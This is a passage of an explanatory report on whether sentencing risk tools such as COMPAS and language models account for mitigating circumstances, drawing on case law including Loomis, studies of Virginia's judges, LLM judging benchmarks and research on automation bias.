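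In American death penalty cases, defendants have a constitutional right to have mitigating facts considered. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that made death the automatic sentence for first-degree murder. James Woodson had waited in the car during a robbery in which another man shot a shop worker. He said one of the robbers had hit him and threatened to kill him if he didn't come along. Under the law, neither his role nor the threat could affect the sentence.

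Two years later, in *Lockett v. Ohio*, the Court reviewed a law that allowed only a short list of mitigating factors. Sandra Lockett had driven the getaway car from a pawnshop robbery in which an accomplice shot the owner. Ohio's list did not include her minor role or her age, 21. The Court overturned her death sentence. Its lead opinion said the sentencer must be free to consider anything about the defendant's character, record or offence that she offers as a reason for a lesser sentence. The Court applied the same principle in the cases of Eddings and Penry, described earlier.

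The right does not extend to most other sentences. In *Harmelin v. Michigan* (1991), the Court upheld a mandatory sentence of life without parole for a man with no earlier felony conviction who had more than 650 grams of cocaine. *Miller v. Alabama* (2012) barred mandatory life without parole for offenders under 18. Otherwise, a legislature can generally set a minimum prison term that mitigation cannot lower. Where judges have a choice, state law often calls for them to fit the sentence to the individual.

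### What COMPAS takes in

The company Northpointe designed COMPAS to help corrections departments place, supervise and treat offenders. Staff fill it in from the offender's criminal file and an interview. CloudNine, relaying a press report, describes 137 questions on criminal and parole history, age, employment, social life, education, community ties, drug use and beliefs. The judge's report has three bars that rate, from one to ten, the risk of misconduct before trial, any reoffending and violent reoffending. According to the court opinion in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, published on FindLaw, the scores depend largely on criminal history and to a limited extent on facts such as drug use and criminal associates.

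None of those topics covers why the offender committed the present crime or what part he played in it. Adding a question about threats might make no difference. Suppose 1,000 offenders have the same record, 100 of them acted under threat, and 40% of both groups reoffend. If *X* is the record and *C* is the fact of coercion, then

P(reoffends | *X* and *C*) = P(reoffends | *X*) = 40%.

A modeller who tested the new question would find that it didn't help predict risk and would leave it out. Even a perfect estimate of these offenders' risk would therefore not reflect the threats. A judge who wants to reduce a sentence because of coercion has to assess blame separately from risk.

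Limiting retributivism is one way to combine blame and risk. The judge uses blame to set the range of sentences the offender could deserve, and may then use risk to choose a sentence within that range. The article *Assessing Risk* reports that courts using risk assessment tools have generally taken this approach. For example, a willing getaway driver might deserve two to four years, and a coerced driver one to two. If both have high risk scores, the judge could give the willing driver four years and the coerced driver two. A judge who starts from the risk scores without first setting these ranges may give both drivers the same sentence.

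Judges may also know things that would improve the forecast itself. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and software, notes that a judge can see remorse or a gang tattoo, which the tool's data may leave out. It adds that judges also react to uninformative things, such as their own tiredness or a defendant's demeanour. Remorse illustrates both points, since a judge has to infer it largely from how the defendant speaks and behaves.

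Wisconsin's Department of Corrections expects its staff to disagree with a risk score in about 10% of cases, because of mitigating or aggravating circumstances "to which the assessment is not sensitive". The 10% is an expected rate, not a count of actual disagreements. It includes cases where the circumstances make an offender more dangerous, and it covers errors about an offender's risk, not about how much the offender is to blame.

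### *State v. Loomis*

In 2013 Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and said he had only driven the car afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two less serious charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. The prosecution dropped the other charges, but under the plea agreement the judge could still consider them at sentencing.

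COMPAS rated Loomis a high risk on all three of its risk scales. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process. He said he could not check its accuracy because Northpointe kept the formula secret. He also objected that the score described a group, though he had a right to an individual sentence, and that it took his gender into account. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. It held that Loomis could check the answers in the report, such as his 12 previous arrests, and could argue that other facts made the score wrong. The judge was free to disagree with the score, and the court thought that using gender made it more accurate.

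This reasoning works better for wrong data than for mitigation. A defendant can prove that he has eight arrests instead of 12. But if his answers are correct and the tool omits a mitigating circumstance, he can only ask the judge to give the score less weight, without knowing how the tool calculated it.

In State v. Loomis, the Wisconsin Supreme Court limited how judges may use COMPAS risk scores. Judges may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and they must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. They may consider the score when deciding whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision, as long as it is not the deciding factor. The permitted and prohibited uses are hard to separate in practice, because a judge who considers an offender too dangerous for supervision will normally send them to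 prison. The trial judge had cited Loomis's score when ruling out probation, and the Supreme Court upheld the sentence because other factors supported it.

The court also required five written warnings in any report to a judge that includes a COMPAS score:

- The company keeps its method secret.
- The score can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Nobody has yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.
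- Some studies have questioned whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- The company developed it for decisions that the corrections department makes after sentencing.

None of the warnings to the judge mentions that the score leaves out blame, although the opinion calls risk assessment "a poor fit" for deciding how long or severe a sentence should be.

Critics doubted that the warnings would change much. *State v. Loomis* (2017), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, argues that judges cannot tell how far to discount a score without knowing how strong the criticisms are. It adds that most judges are unlikely to understand the tools, and that people tend to give more weight to numerical assessments that seem expert than to other evidence. That other evidence could include the offender's own account. *Algorithmic Injustice* also objects that the court offered only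 a series of warning labels. EPIC's *Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Use of Sentencing Algorithms, But Recognizes Risks* (2016) quotes Danielle Citron on people's tendency to rely on automated decisions "even when they suspect system malfunction".

These critics are predicting how judges will behave, and none of them tested their predictions. In some courts, judges have easily resisted a score. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, interviewed 23 judges and other criminal justice officials in Pennsylvania and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored the state's new sentencing tool.

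A hearing lets a defendant explain himself, but the judge may not believe him. The question that mattered most to Loomis was whether he had taken part in the shooting, and the judge did not need COMPAS to decide it. The judge heard Loomis's account, found it inconsistent with the facts and treated the shooting as a serious aggravating factor.

### How Virginia's judges used risk scores

The most detailed evidence on how judges treat scores comes from Virginia. The state abolished parole in 1994 and increased sentences for violent crime. To free prison beds, it aimed to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison. From July 2002, it used a risk tool statewide to select those offenders.

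The tool covered people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who would have gone to jail or prison under the state's sentencing guidelines. Its designers studied 1,500 earlier offenders to find what predicted a new felony conviction within three years. The tool gave points for the type of offence, age, gender, employment, marital status and criminal record. If the total was low enough, the sentencing form recommended an alternative punishment, such as probation. Judges could ignore the recommendation.

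Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders whose risk scores fell just below the cut-off for recommending an alternative to incarceration with very similar offenders just above it. Those just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter, so the scores did influence judges. But only 44% of the people the tool recommended for an alternative received one, along with 16% of those it did not recommend.

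*Judging Risk*, another study of Virginia, found a similar rate of 42% and very wide variation between judges. A refusal did not always mean the judge disagreed with the tool about the offender. Most of the judges surveyed said their area lacked adequate alternatives to prison.

Stevenson and Doleac also looked for traits that predicted a departure from the score. The table converts the estimates in their appendix into percentages. These estimates compare people with the same risk score and recommended sentence, after adjusting for differences between judges and for a second risk estimate that the researchers built.

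| Offender's trait | Difference in sentence length |
|---|---|
| Young (under 23) | 23% shorter |
| Female | 12% shorter |
| Married | 8% shorter |
| Unemployed | 7% shorter |
| Black | 13% longer |

Judges gave young offenders shorter sentences, treating youth as mitigation even though the tool counted it against the offender. Stevenson and Doleac think judges departed from the score to pursue other aims, such as matching the sentence to blame or showing mercy. They found no sign that judges did so because they were better than the tool at predicting who would reoffend.

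The data did not include remorse, threats or a minor role, so the study cannot show how often judges reduced a sentence for those reasons. The figure for Black offenders also shows a drawback of discretion, which lets judges consider a hard childhood but also lets them treat people unequally. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) cites the study to argue that the effect of any algorithm depends on the people who use it.

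In the 2019 version of Stevenson and Doleac's study, young offenders' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older offenders after the risk assessment tool was introduced. In a simulation of full compliance, where judges always followed the tool, the increase was 15 points. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude in the published version that full compliance would also have reduced incarceration overall. That reduction depends on what happens to the other offenders, and in the four alternative simulations in their appendix, the change in the incarceration rate ranges from a fall of 19 percentage points to a rise of 5.

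Total incarceration did not detectably change, because longer sentences for people with high scores offset shorter ones for people with low scores. The researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

Judges may have lost little accuracy by departing from the tool. Given a random reoffender and a random non-reoffender, the tool scores the reoffender higher about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. A more complex model that Stevenson and Doleac trained on more data reached 59%. Other sentencing tools do somewhat better, at between 57% and 75% in the larger studies that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite.

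A low score may make it easier for a judge to be lenient. Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders can only raise the top of the recommended range, yet average sentences for rape fell after it was introduced. Many judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for jailing someone who would not have reoffended. Stevenson and Doleac suggest, as one possibility, that a low score protected judges from blame if a lenient decision went wrong. It could also protect a judge who finds the mitigation persuasive but fears a public outcry.

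### Whether following the score reduces reoffending

A later study of Virginia's risk tool for nonviolent offenders reached a more favourable conclusion. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) describes research led by Yi-Jen Ho on more than 50,000 convictions. The tool's recommendations made low-risk offenders 16% more likely to avoid incarceration for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny, and shortened jail terms by nearly a month on average. This is compatible with Stevenson and Doleac's finding of no overall change, because Ho's figures cover only people recommended for leniency and exclude those whose high scores led to longer sentences.

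About 14% of offenders reoffended when judges followed a recommendation for an alternative punishment, compared with 25.7% when judges rejected the recommendation and chose incarceration. Ho concluded that following the tool's advice reduces both incarceration and reoffending.

The comparison does not establish the second half of that claim, because judges chose whom to lock up. Suppose the tool recommends 1,000 people for an alternative and, as in *Judging Risk*, judges agree in 420 cases and refuse in 580. At Ho's rates, 59 of the first group and 149 of the second would reoffend, or 20.8% of the whole 1,000. Suppose also that incarceration has no effect on whether anyone reoffends. Judges could still have produced these figures by noticing warning signs that the tool missed and locking up the 580 people who were more likely to reoffend. In that case, following the tool every time would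 leave reoffending at 20.8%.

Jail may also have made people reoffend by causing them to lose their jobs and homes. Separating these explanations requires comparing people who were alike before the judge decided. Stevenson and Doleac came closer to this by using the cut-off, and found that incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing. This is partly because people in prison have little opportunity to commit new crimes outside. The result applies most directly to offenders near the cut-off, but it is better evidence of the effect of incarceration than the gap between 14% and 25.7%.

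Ho also found that when the tool recommended an alternative to incarceration, judges rejected it more often for Black offenders, who were 6% less likely to get probation than similar white offenders and received jail terms about a month longer. Ho would encourage judges to reconsider before departing from the tool's advice. A court could limit this step to departures that make the sentence harsher, so that it doesn't discourage judges from acting on mitigating circumstances.

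### Departures from fixed guidelines

Sentencing guidelines offer a rough check on how often any formula leaves out something a judge thinks important. Federal judges may depart from the range their guidelines recommend. The formula already includes some common mitigation, and normally gives a lower range to an offender who played a minor part or accepts responsibility.

Annual data from the US Sentencing Commission show that roughly half of federal sentences in recent years were below the range set by the sentencing guidelines. Many of these reductions reward defendants who helped the prosecution or pleaded guilty under a fast-track programme. In other cases, the judge thinks the range is too harsh for a whole class of crime, such as some drug offences. The share of sentences below the range therefore does not measure how often the guidelines miss an extenuating circumstance.

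Judges record their reasons on a form with boxes for factors such as age, family ties, remorse and mental condition. But they most often give broad reasons, such as the offender's history and characteristics or the nature of the offence. These could refer to an abusive childhood or to a short criminal record that the formula had already counted. The categories also changed in November 2025, when the Commission removed most of its manual's specific grounds for departure. Judges can still consider the same facts under the general sentencing law.

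Judges depart from Virginia's guidelines far less often. Stevenson and Doleac report that since 2000 about 80% of sentences have fallen within the recommended range, about 10% above it and about 10% below. This is partly because Virginia based its ranges largely on sentences its judges were already giving. The state also requires judges to justify departures in writing, and since 2009 legislators have formally considered compliance when deciding whether to reappoint them. A low departure rate can therefore mean that the formula fits most cases, or that judges are reluctant to depart from it when it doesn't.

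### Sentencing software in Malaysia and the rule in China

Courts in the Malaysian states of Sabah and Sarawak have gone further than Virginia by testing software that recommends the sentence itself. The pilot began in 2020 with cases of drug possession and rape. The software compared recorded features of a case, such as the weight of the drugs, with those of cases from 2014 to 2019. Its developer, a company owned by the Sarawak government, removed race from the factors after consultations.

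An analysis by the Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian policy institute, found that judges in the pilot followed the software's recommended sentence in about a third of cases. In others, they gave a shorter sentence because of mitigating factors, or a longer one because they thought the recommendation too weak a deterrent. The judges did not treat the software's recommendation as final, but the one-third figure does not show how many departures were due to mitigation or how large the departures were.

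China's Supreme People's Court set a general rule in 2022 that AI may assist judges but not decide cases. Judges may use the software's output only for reference, and they remain responsible for the decision. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) describes Chinese systems that find similar cases and draft judgments. As with the planned benefit rulings in Nevada, a judge could sign a draft without noticing a fact that sets the defendant apart from those in the similar cases. Brazil, by contrast, forbids its courts to use AI for certain tasks, including predicting reoffending from personality traits.

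In 2025, Virginia adopted a rule like China's. The Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025) requires a human to make every sentencing decision. Defendants may challenge an AI recommendation in any way the law already permits, but the section does not create a new kind of appeal.

### What a higher court reviews

An offender can often ask a higher court to review a sentence, but this usually differs from the human appeal that borrowers and patients seek. The higher court normally works from the record of the first hearing. It looks for a mistake by the judge instead of deciding the sentence again. In Wisconsin, appeal courts check whether the judge explained the sentence, relied on facts in the record and applied the law correctly. An offender who says the judge relied on something improper has to prove it by "clear and convincing evidence". If his lawyer never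 mentioned that he had acted under threat, the appeal court will usually not consider it.

This standard also makes it hard to challenge the influence of a score. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) discusses *Brooks v. Commonwealth*, a 2004 Virginia case in which the risk score led to a longer recommended sentence. Evidence suggested that the judge preferred that recommendation to a shorter one calculated without the score. The appeal court upheld the sentence because the judge had discretion to choose any term between two and ten years, and it did not ask how much he had relied on the score.

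Loomis came somewhat closer to having his sentence reconsidered when he asked the trial court to resentence him. At a new hearing, an expert testified that COMPAS could overestimate an individual's risk and should not influence decisions about prison. But the same judge who had sentenced Loomis heard this evidence. He said that he had used the score only to corroborate his findings and would have imposed the same sentence without it, which may have been true but which nobody could test.

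Under English law, a person sentenced in a magistrates' court, which handles less serious crime, can appeal to the Crown Court, where a different judge hears the mitigation again and decides the sentence anew. The offender can raise facts that nobody mentioned the first time. The Crown Court can also impose a harsher sentence, up to the magistrates' maximum, so appealing is risky even for someone with strong mitigation.

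## Language models given sentencing and judging tasks

A risk tool such as COMPAS uses only the information its form collects. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can read the whole case file, including a defence lawyer's account of a threat or a letter from an employer. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports an April 2026 lecture in which the law professor Eric Posner cited surveys suggesting that most US federal judges already use AI tools in some capacity.

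Reading the file helps most with one of the four ways of missing a fact described earlier, where the fact is on record but has no place in a scorecard. But a model can still fail when the fact is in the file. If the file records that a gang had threatened the getaway driver's daughter, a model asked to draft the judgment might leave out the threat, or describe it accurately and then propose the same sentence as for a willing driver. A researcher can detect the omission by reading the draft. To test whether the threat affects the proposed sentence, she has to submit the same case twice, with and without the threat, and compare the results.

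### Finding mitigation in Chinese judgments

*ChJGBench* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine language models could recognise mitigation in 1,022 real criminal judgments from China. Each model received the charges, the defence and the court's findings of fact, and had to write the court's reasoning and ruling. For every defendant, the researchers checked whether the model's draft and the real judgment each recognised a mitigating circumstance. Their examples of mitigation include surrendering to the police, confessing, showing remorse, paying compensation and obtaining the victim's forgiveness.

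| Model | Mitigation present or absent | Repeat offender or not | Length of sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Grok-4 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| LegalOne | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
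| WisdomInterrogatory | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.60 |

The scores in the first two columns are macro-averaged F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1. For defendants with mitigation, F1 is

2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

The researchers calculated the same figure for defendants without mitigation and averaged the two. This prevents a model from scoring well by labelling every defendant as having mitigation. If 90 of 100 defendants had mitigation and a model labelled all 100 that way, it would score 0.95 on the first group and 0 on the second, for an average of 0.47. The seven models at 0.96 or 0.97 must therefore have been good at recognising both kinds of case. WisdomInterrogatory, a model built for legal work, did poorly on more than mitigation. It scored 0.47 on naming the charge, while every other model scored at least 0.96.

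These results are excellent, but this version of the task is easy because it asks only whether any mitigation was present. If a defendant confessed and had also acted under threat, a draft that mentioned the confession but missed the threat would get full marks. The researchers' examples of mitigation are also factors that courts routinely look for, and a model could learn to expect them from the three sample judgments in its instructions.

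The models also worked from facts the court had already established. A judge who intends to reduce a sentence because of a confession will normally record the confession in the findings of fact. The models did not have to find it in interview transcripts, or decide whether to believe a defendant who said he had been threatened. Because the researchers treated the court's judgment as the correct answer, a model could lose marks for finding a mitigating fact the court had overlooked. Hu, Kong and colleagues also warn that the models may have seen some of the judgments in training, because the judgments came from a public website.

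For prison terms, the last column measures how close the model's sentence was to the court's. If the court gave *b* months and the model gave *a*, the score is

1 − |*a* − *b*| / max(*a*, *b*).

A model that proposed either 18 or 32 months when the court gave 24 would score 0.75. The leading models averaged between 0.72 and 0.79, so their sentences often differed substantially from the court's, even though they almost always recognised whether there was mitigation.

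The benchmark is good evidence of whether the models notice recorded mitigation, but it provides very little information about how much weight they give it, and it does not establish that they gave it too little. The score does not show whether a model was too harsh or too lenient, and the models made other mistakes that affect sentences, such as misjudging whether a defendant was legally a repeat offender. Two Chinese judges given the same file would also sometimes disagree on the number of months.

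### Files that follow the prosecution's account

Models do worse when the description of the facts favours the prosecution. For *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Jeong and Lee (2026) collected 3,412 South Korean criminal cases that ended in acquittal. They argue that the facts in written judgments often follow the prosecution's narrative, even when the court acquits, and that models trained on such texts treat the narrative as true. One existing system adapted for legal judgments wrongly found 83% of the defendants guilty.

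Jeong and Lee's own system breaks the decision into three questions. Did the defendant do what the offence requires? Did something justify it, such as self-defence? Can the defendant be held responsible, or was he insane, for instance? At each step, a language model acting as judge gives an initial answer, writes the best argument for the defence, and then reconsiders its answer as judge. With this procedure, the small model Qwen-2.5-7B wrongly found only 17% of the defendants guilty.

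The defence argument achieved less than the drop from 83% to 17% suggests, because the 83% comes from a system that was trained differently. That system learned from innocent cases that a computer had made by rewriting guilty ones, and Jeong and Lee think it came to rely on artificial clues. When several copies of Qwen-2.5-7B debated the case instead, the model got 43% of the acquittals wrong.

In a test on Chinese cases, adding the defence argument to an otherwise similar procedure cut wrongful findings of guilt from 53% to 11%, but raised the share of guilty defendants whom the model cleared from 4% to 34%. The Korean cases could not show this kind of error because every defendant in them had been acquitted, so a model that cleared everyone would have had a perfect record. Jeong and Lee describe the defence role as a counterweight that moves the dividing line between guilty and not guilty,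 rather than as an improvement in reasoning.

Self-defence and insanity can clear a defendant completely, while mitigation only reduces the sentence. But the study suggests that models may not score as highly as they do on ChJGBench when the fact that helps the defendant appears only in passing, in the other side's account.

### Sympathy and precedent in a war crimes appeal

The best-known experiment on how models weigh a defendant's circumstances concerns sympathy. In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal that other researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The appeal was based on a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, 2025). The original researchers had written four versions, varying whether the defendant was portrayed sympathetically and whether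 the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. The judges had to uphold or overturn that decision.

Precedent, but not sympathy, strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions. The federal judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students in the same experiment decided much as GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran reworded the instructions in several ways to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, but none worked.

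If the researchers divided the 31 judges evenly among the four versions, only about eight judges read each one, so the size of the human effect is uncertain. In his lecture, Posner described the judges as influenced "at the margins".

The experiment is also a poor test of mitigation. The judges were hearing an appeal, in which the defendant's likeable qualities were not supposed to matter. The threat matters when a judge sentences the coerced driver, and the law may require the judge to consider it. A model that treats a charming and a repellent war criminal alike could still give the coerced driver a shorter sentence than a willing one. Posner and Saran's result is better evidence of how a model treats circumstances that the law does not recognise.

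### GPT-5 and a question about car accidents

*Silicon Formalism*, a later study by Posner and Saran, gave GPT-5 another case that researchers had tried on judges, in this instance 61 federal judges. According to *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, a French account of the study, the case involved a car accident, and the judge had to choose which state's law applied. Wyoming's courts follow a fixed rule and apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota's use a looser standard, which the researchers took to mean applying the law of the state where both parties lived. The researchers varied which state's court heard the case, where the accident happened and whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic.

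GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro chose the legally correct answer every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time, according to *AI jako soudce*, an article in the Czech magazine Computertrends. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92%, o4-mini 79%, Llama 4 Maverick 75%, and Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 50% each.

Sympathy had no statistically significant effect on GPT-5 or on the judges, so this study found no difference between them in that respect, although people sometimes cite it as evidence that AI judges lack mercy. It shows that a recent model can apply a legal test with great consistency. It is less clear that all the judges' other answers were mistakes, because a standard like South Dakota's leaves room for judgment and the researchers had to assume that it led to one correct answer.

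### Law or justice, with little balance between them

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, studied cases in which a rule and justice conflict. They ran six experiments with short written scenarios and compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The experiments produced about 50,000 decisions, so the estimates are precise for these scenarios, but the scenarios may not be typical of real disputes.

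People balanced law and justice, while the models mostly followed whichever one the instructions named. When Katz and Zamir told them to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their reasons, and when told to decide according to justice, they disregarded the legal rules. Requiring reasons or supplying precedents made little difference. The models became somewhat less rigid when asked to consider sympathy for the parties, or to predict a judge's decision instead of making their own, but they remained far more rigid than people.

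If this pattern holds for credit, whether the woman with the coerced debt gets a loan could depend on one sentence in the bank's instructions to the model. A model told to apply the lending rules would refuse her because of the default, while one told to be fair might approve her but also approve blameless borrowers who could not repay. The bank needs an approach between these two, closer to Aristotle's equity.

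The problem should be smaller where the rule already includes the exception, as in Fannie Mae's guide and much sentencing law. A model that follows such rules closely would have to consider the circumstances they cover, but it would still be likely to fail people whose circumstances the rule-makers had not foreseen.

Katz's other research comes closer to the case of a borrower asking for leniency. Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law* describes experiments on contracts in which one party runs into genuine hardship. People sometimes gave up their contractual rights and even shared the loss. GPT-4o almost never shared the loss, and its answers treated strict enforcement as legally and morally correct. Those answers addressed whether enforcement was right despite the hardship, so at least in this setting, the model did not simply overlook the hardship.

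### Closeness to the average judge

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares the sentences that 123 retired judges and versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude gave in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges', and every model came closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges typically did.

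The researchers accept that nobody knows the correct sentence, so they use the judges' average as a conservative benchmark. They argue that a model that comes closer to this average than the judges do is also closer to any plausible correct answer. That does not follow when the average judge has missed something. Suppose five judges sentence an offender to 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 years. The average sentence is 4 years, and the judges are off by an average of 1.2 years. A model that always gives 5 years is off by only 1 year, so it counts as more accurate. But if 2 years was the right sentence, and only the judge who gave it appreciated an important mitigating fact, the model is wrong by 3 years and the judges by an average of 2.

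This case is invented. The judges' average may be a good benchmark if their errors mostly cancel out, but it is least reliable in cases where most decision-makers would go wrong, which are the cases appeals exist for.

*Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), a pilot study on real cases, found that the models' sentences correlated strongly with the courts' and were similarly severe overall. A model that ignored every mitigating circumstance could still produce a strong correlation by giving longer sentences for more serious crimes, as courts do.

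### Failure of mercy or equal treatment

People disagree about whether these results count against the software. A Washington Post column, excerpted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, said the war crimes experiment shows either that human judges are fallible or that they are wiser than the software.

Posner and Saran lean towards seeing human judges' flexibility as wisdom. The bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton quotes their view that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because judges can depart from a rule that would lead to a bad outcome. They also point out that GPT-4o decided like a student, and argue that it must therefore be a worse judge than professionals, unless students are better judges than professionals. On this view, judges learn from experience when to depart from a rule.

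Experience can also teach bad habits. The experienced judges decided differently from the students, but the experiment did not measure whether their sympathetic decisions were more just.

Anyone troubled by inconsistent human judgment can reasonably prefer the model. Judges sympathize more easily with defendants who are articulate or resemble them, and two equally guilty people should not be treated differently because one makes a better impression. In Virginia, the judges who used their discretion to shorten young offenders' sentences also gave Black offenders longer sentences.

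But this defence works only if models ignore irrelevant facts, and in many tests they don't. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) took 1,100 Chinese judicial documents and changed one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex or education, or whether the court had broadcast the trial online. They left out crimes for which the detail could be legally relevant. They tested 16 models on the resulting 177,100 versions of the facts and found inconsistency and bias across the models, with stronger bias on demographic details. Models whose sentences were closer to the real ones tended to be more biased, possibly because they had learned patterns in past sentencing along with the law.

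*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) reports similar results from a smaller test. Liu asked models how much a company should pay employees it had discriminated against. All the models awarded more when the company was prestigious, from about 1.6 to 3.1 times as much. In research on people, the figure was three times. In an embezzlement case, DeepSeek V3.1 gave a doctor about a year more in prison than a receptionist, while the gap was less than four months for ChatGPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Liu averaged only ten answers for each version of a case, and individual awards varied greatly.

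These findings are compatible with GPT-4o's indifference to sympathy. A small influence that would appear in a sentence measured in months may not show up in a yes-or-no appeal. A model may also change a defendant's sentence because of prestige or sex, which should not matter, while ignoring a sympathetic portrait that should be considered.

The method Hu, Xue and colleagues used could help settle this. A researcher could take a real judgment, add or remove a fact that the law treats as mitigating, such as a threat against the defendant, and compare how the model and judges change the sentence. If the model shortened the sentence for a threat but ignored a pleasant manner, its rigidity would look like equal treatment. If it ignored both, a defendant with real mitigation would have a strong reason to want a human judge.

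A model's written explanation is a poor substitute for that experiment. In his lecture, Posner warned that the stated reasons may not be what produced the decision. A draft judgment could discuss the threat to the driver's daughter at length even if the threat had no effect on the proposed sentence, and a person reviewing only the draft could not tell.

### Differences between models and later releases

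Most of the evidence on how much weight models give extenuating circumstances comes from older models. GPT-4o, which was tested on the war crimes appeal and in Katz and Zamir's experiments, dates from 2024. The newest models in these studies, including GPT-5.4, appear in ChJGBench, which mainly tests whether models notice such circumstances. None of the studies covers models released in the second half of 2026.

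Newer models may be even more rigid. In the car accident case, GPT-5 followed the law twice as often as GPT-4.1, and Gemini 3 Pro did so more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Applying rules more skilfully helps when the rules provide for an exception, but it doesn't ensure that a model will recognise when a rule needs an exception it lacks. Hu, Xue and colleagues found no significant relationship between a model's release date and its fairness, so there is also little reason to assume that newer models will be better at disregarding irrelevant facts.

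Results for one model may also not hold for another. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five models advised whether to break a contract when a better deal came along and the other side could receive full compensation. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Models may disagree less about sentencing, since the pilot study on real cases found that different models gave similar sentences. But if two courts bought models that differed this much on mitigation, an offender's sentence would depend on which model the court had bought, much as it now depends on which judge hears the case.

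## Whether human reviewers correct the mistakes

The evidence so far is mixed on whether human reviewers correct automated mistakes. Supporters of appeals expect a person to notice what a scorecard or a language model has missed, but a reviewer can also uphold a wrong refusal or reverse a correct one. Insurers reverse most of the denials that patients appeal. However, car-loan underwriters chose worse loans than software did, and Virginia's judges showed no sign of predicting reoffending better than the risk score they overrode.

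Few researchers have studied appeals directly. Most have studied people who see a machine's recommendation and decide whether to follow it, usually without hearing from the person affected.

### Why people go along with a machine

Automation bias, or undue trust in a machine's output, leads to errors of omission and commission. A loan officer who never asks about an illness because the software did not flag the file makes an error of omission. If she has a hospital letter about the illness and still upholds the refusal because the score is low, she makes an error of commission.

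Wrong automated suggestions can mislead experts too. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

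People also accept more errors when disagreeing takes work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people who checked labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer wrong labels when a correction required extra effort, or when they already viewed AI favourably. A bank would create the same incentive if it let reviewers uphold a refusal with one click but made them write a page to justify each reversal.

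Better software can make reviewers less likely to catch mistakes. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a study of recruitment, Dell'Acqua argues that people have more reason to delegate to AI as it improves, and so make less effort to check it. If one in 20 of a scorecard's refusals is wrong, an employee who has just checked 19 correct ones has little reason to study the next closely. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites research by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

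Automation bias varies in strength. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants first made an identification themselves, then saw an AI's advice and could change their answer. In both groups, they switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 9% of the time or less. Committing to an answer first may have protected them, although the task was also very different from reading a mammogram.

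### Green's argument against relying on oversight

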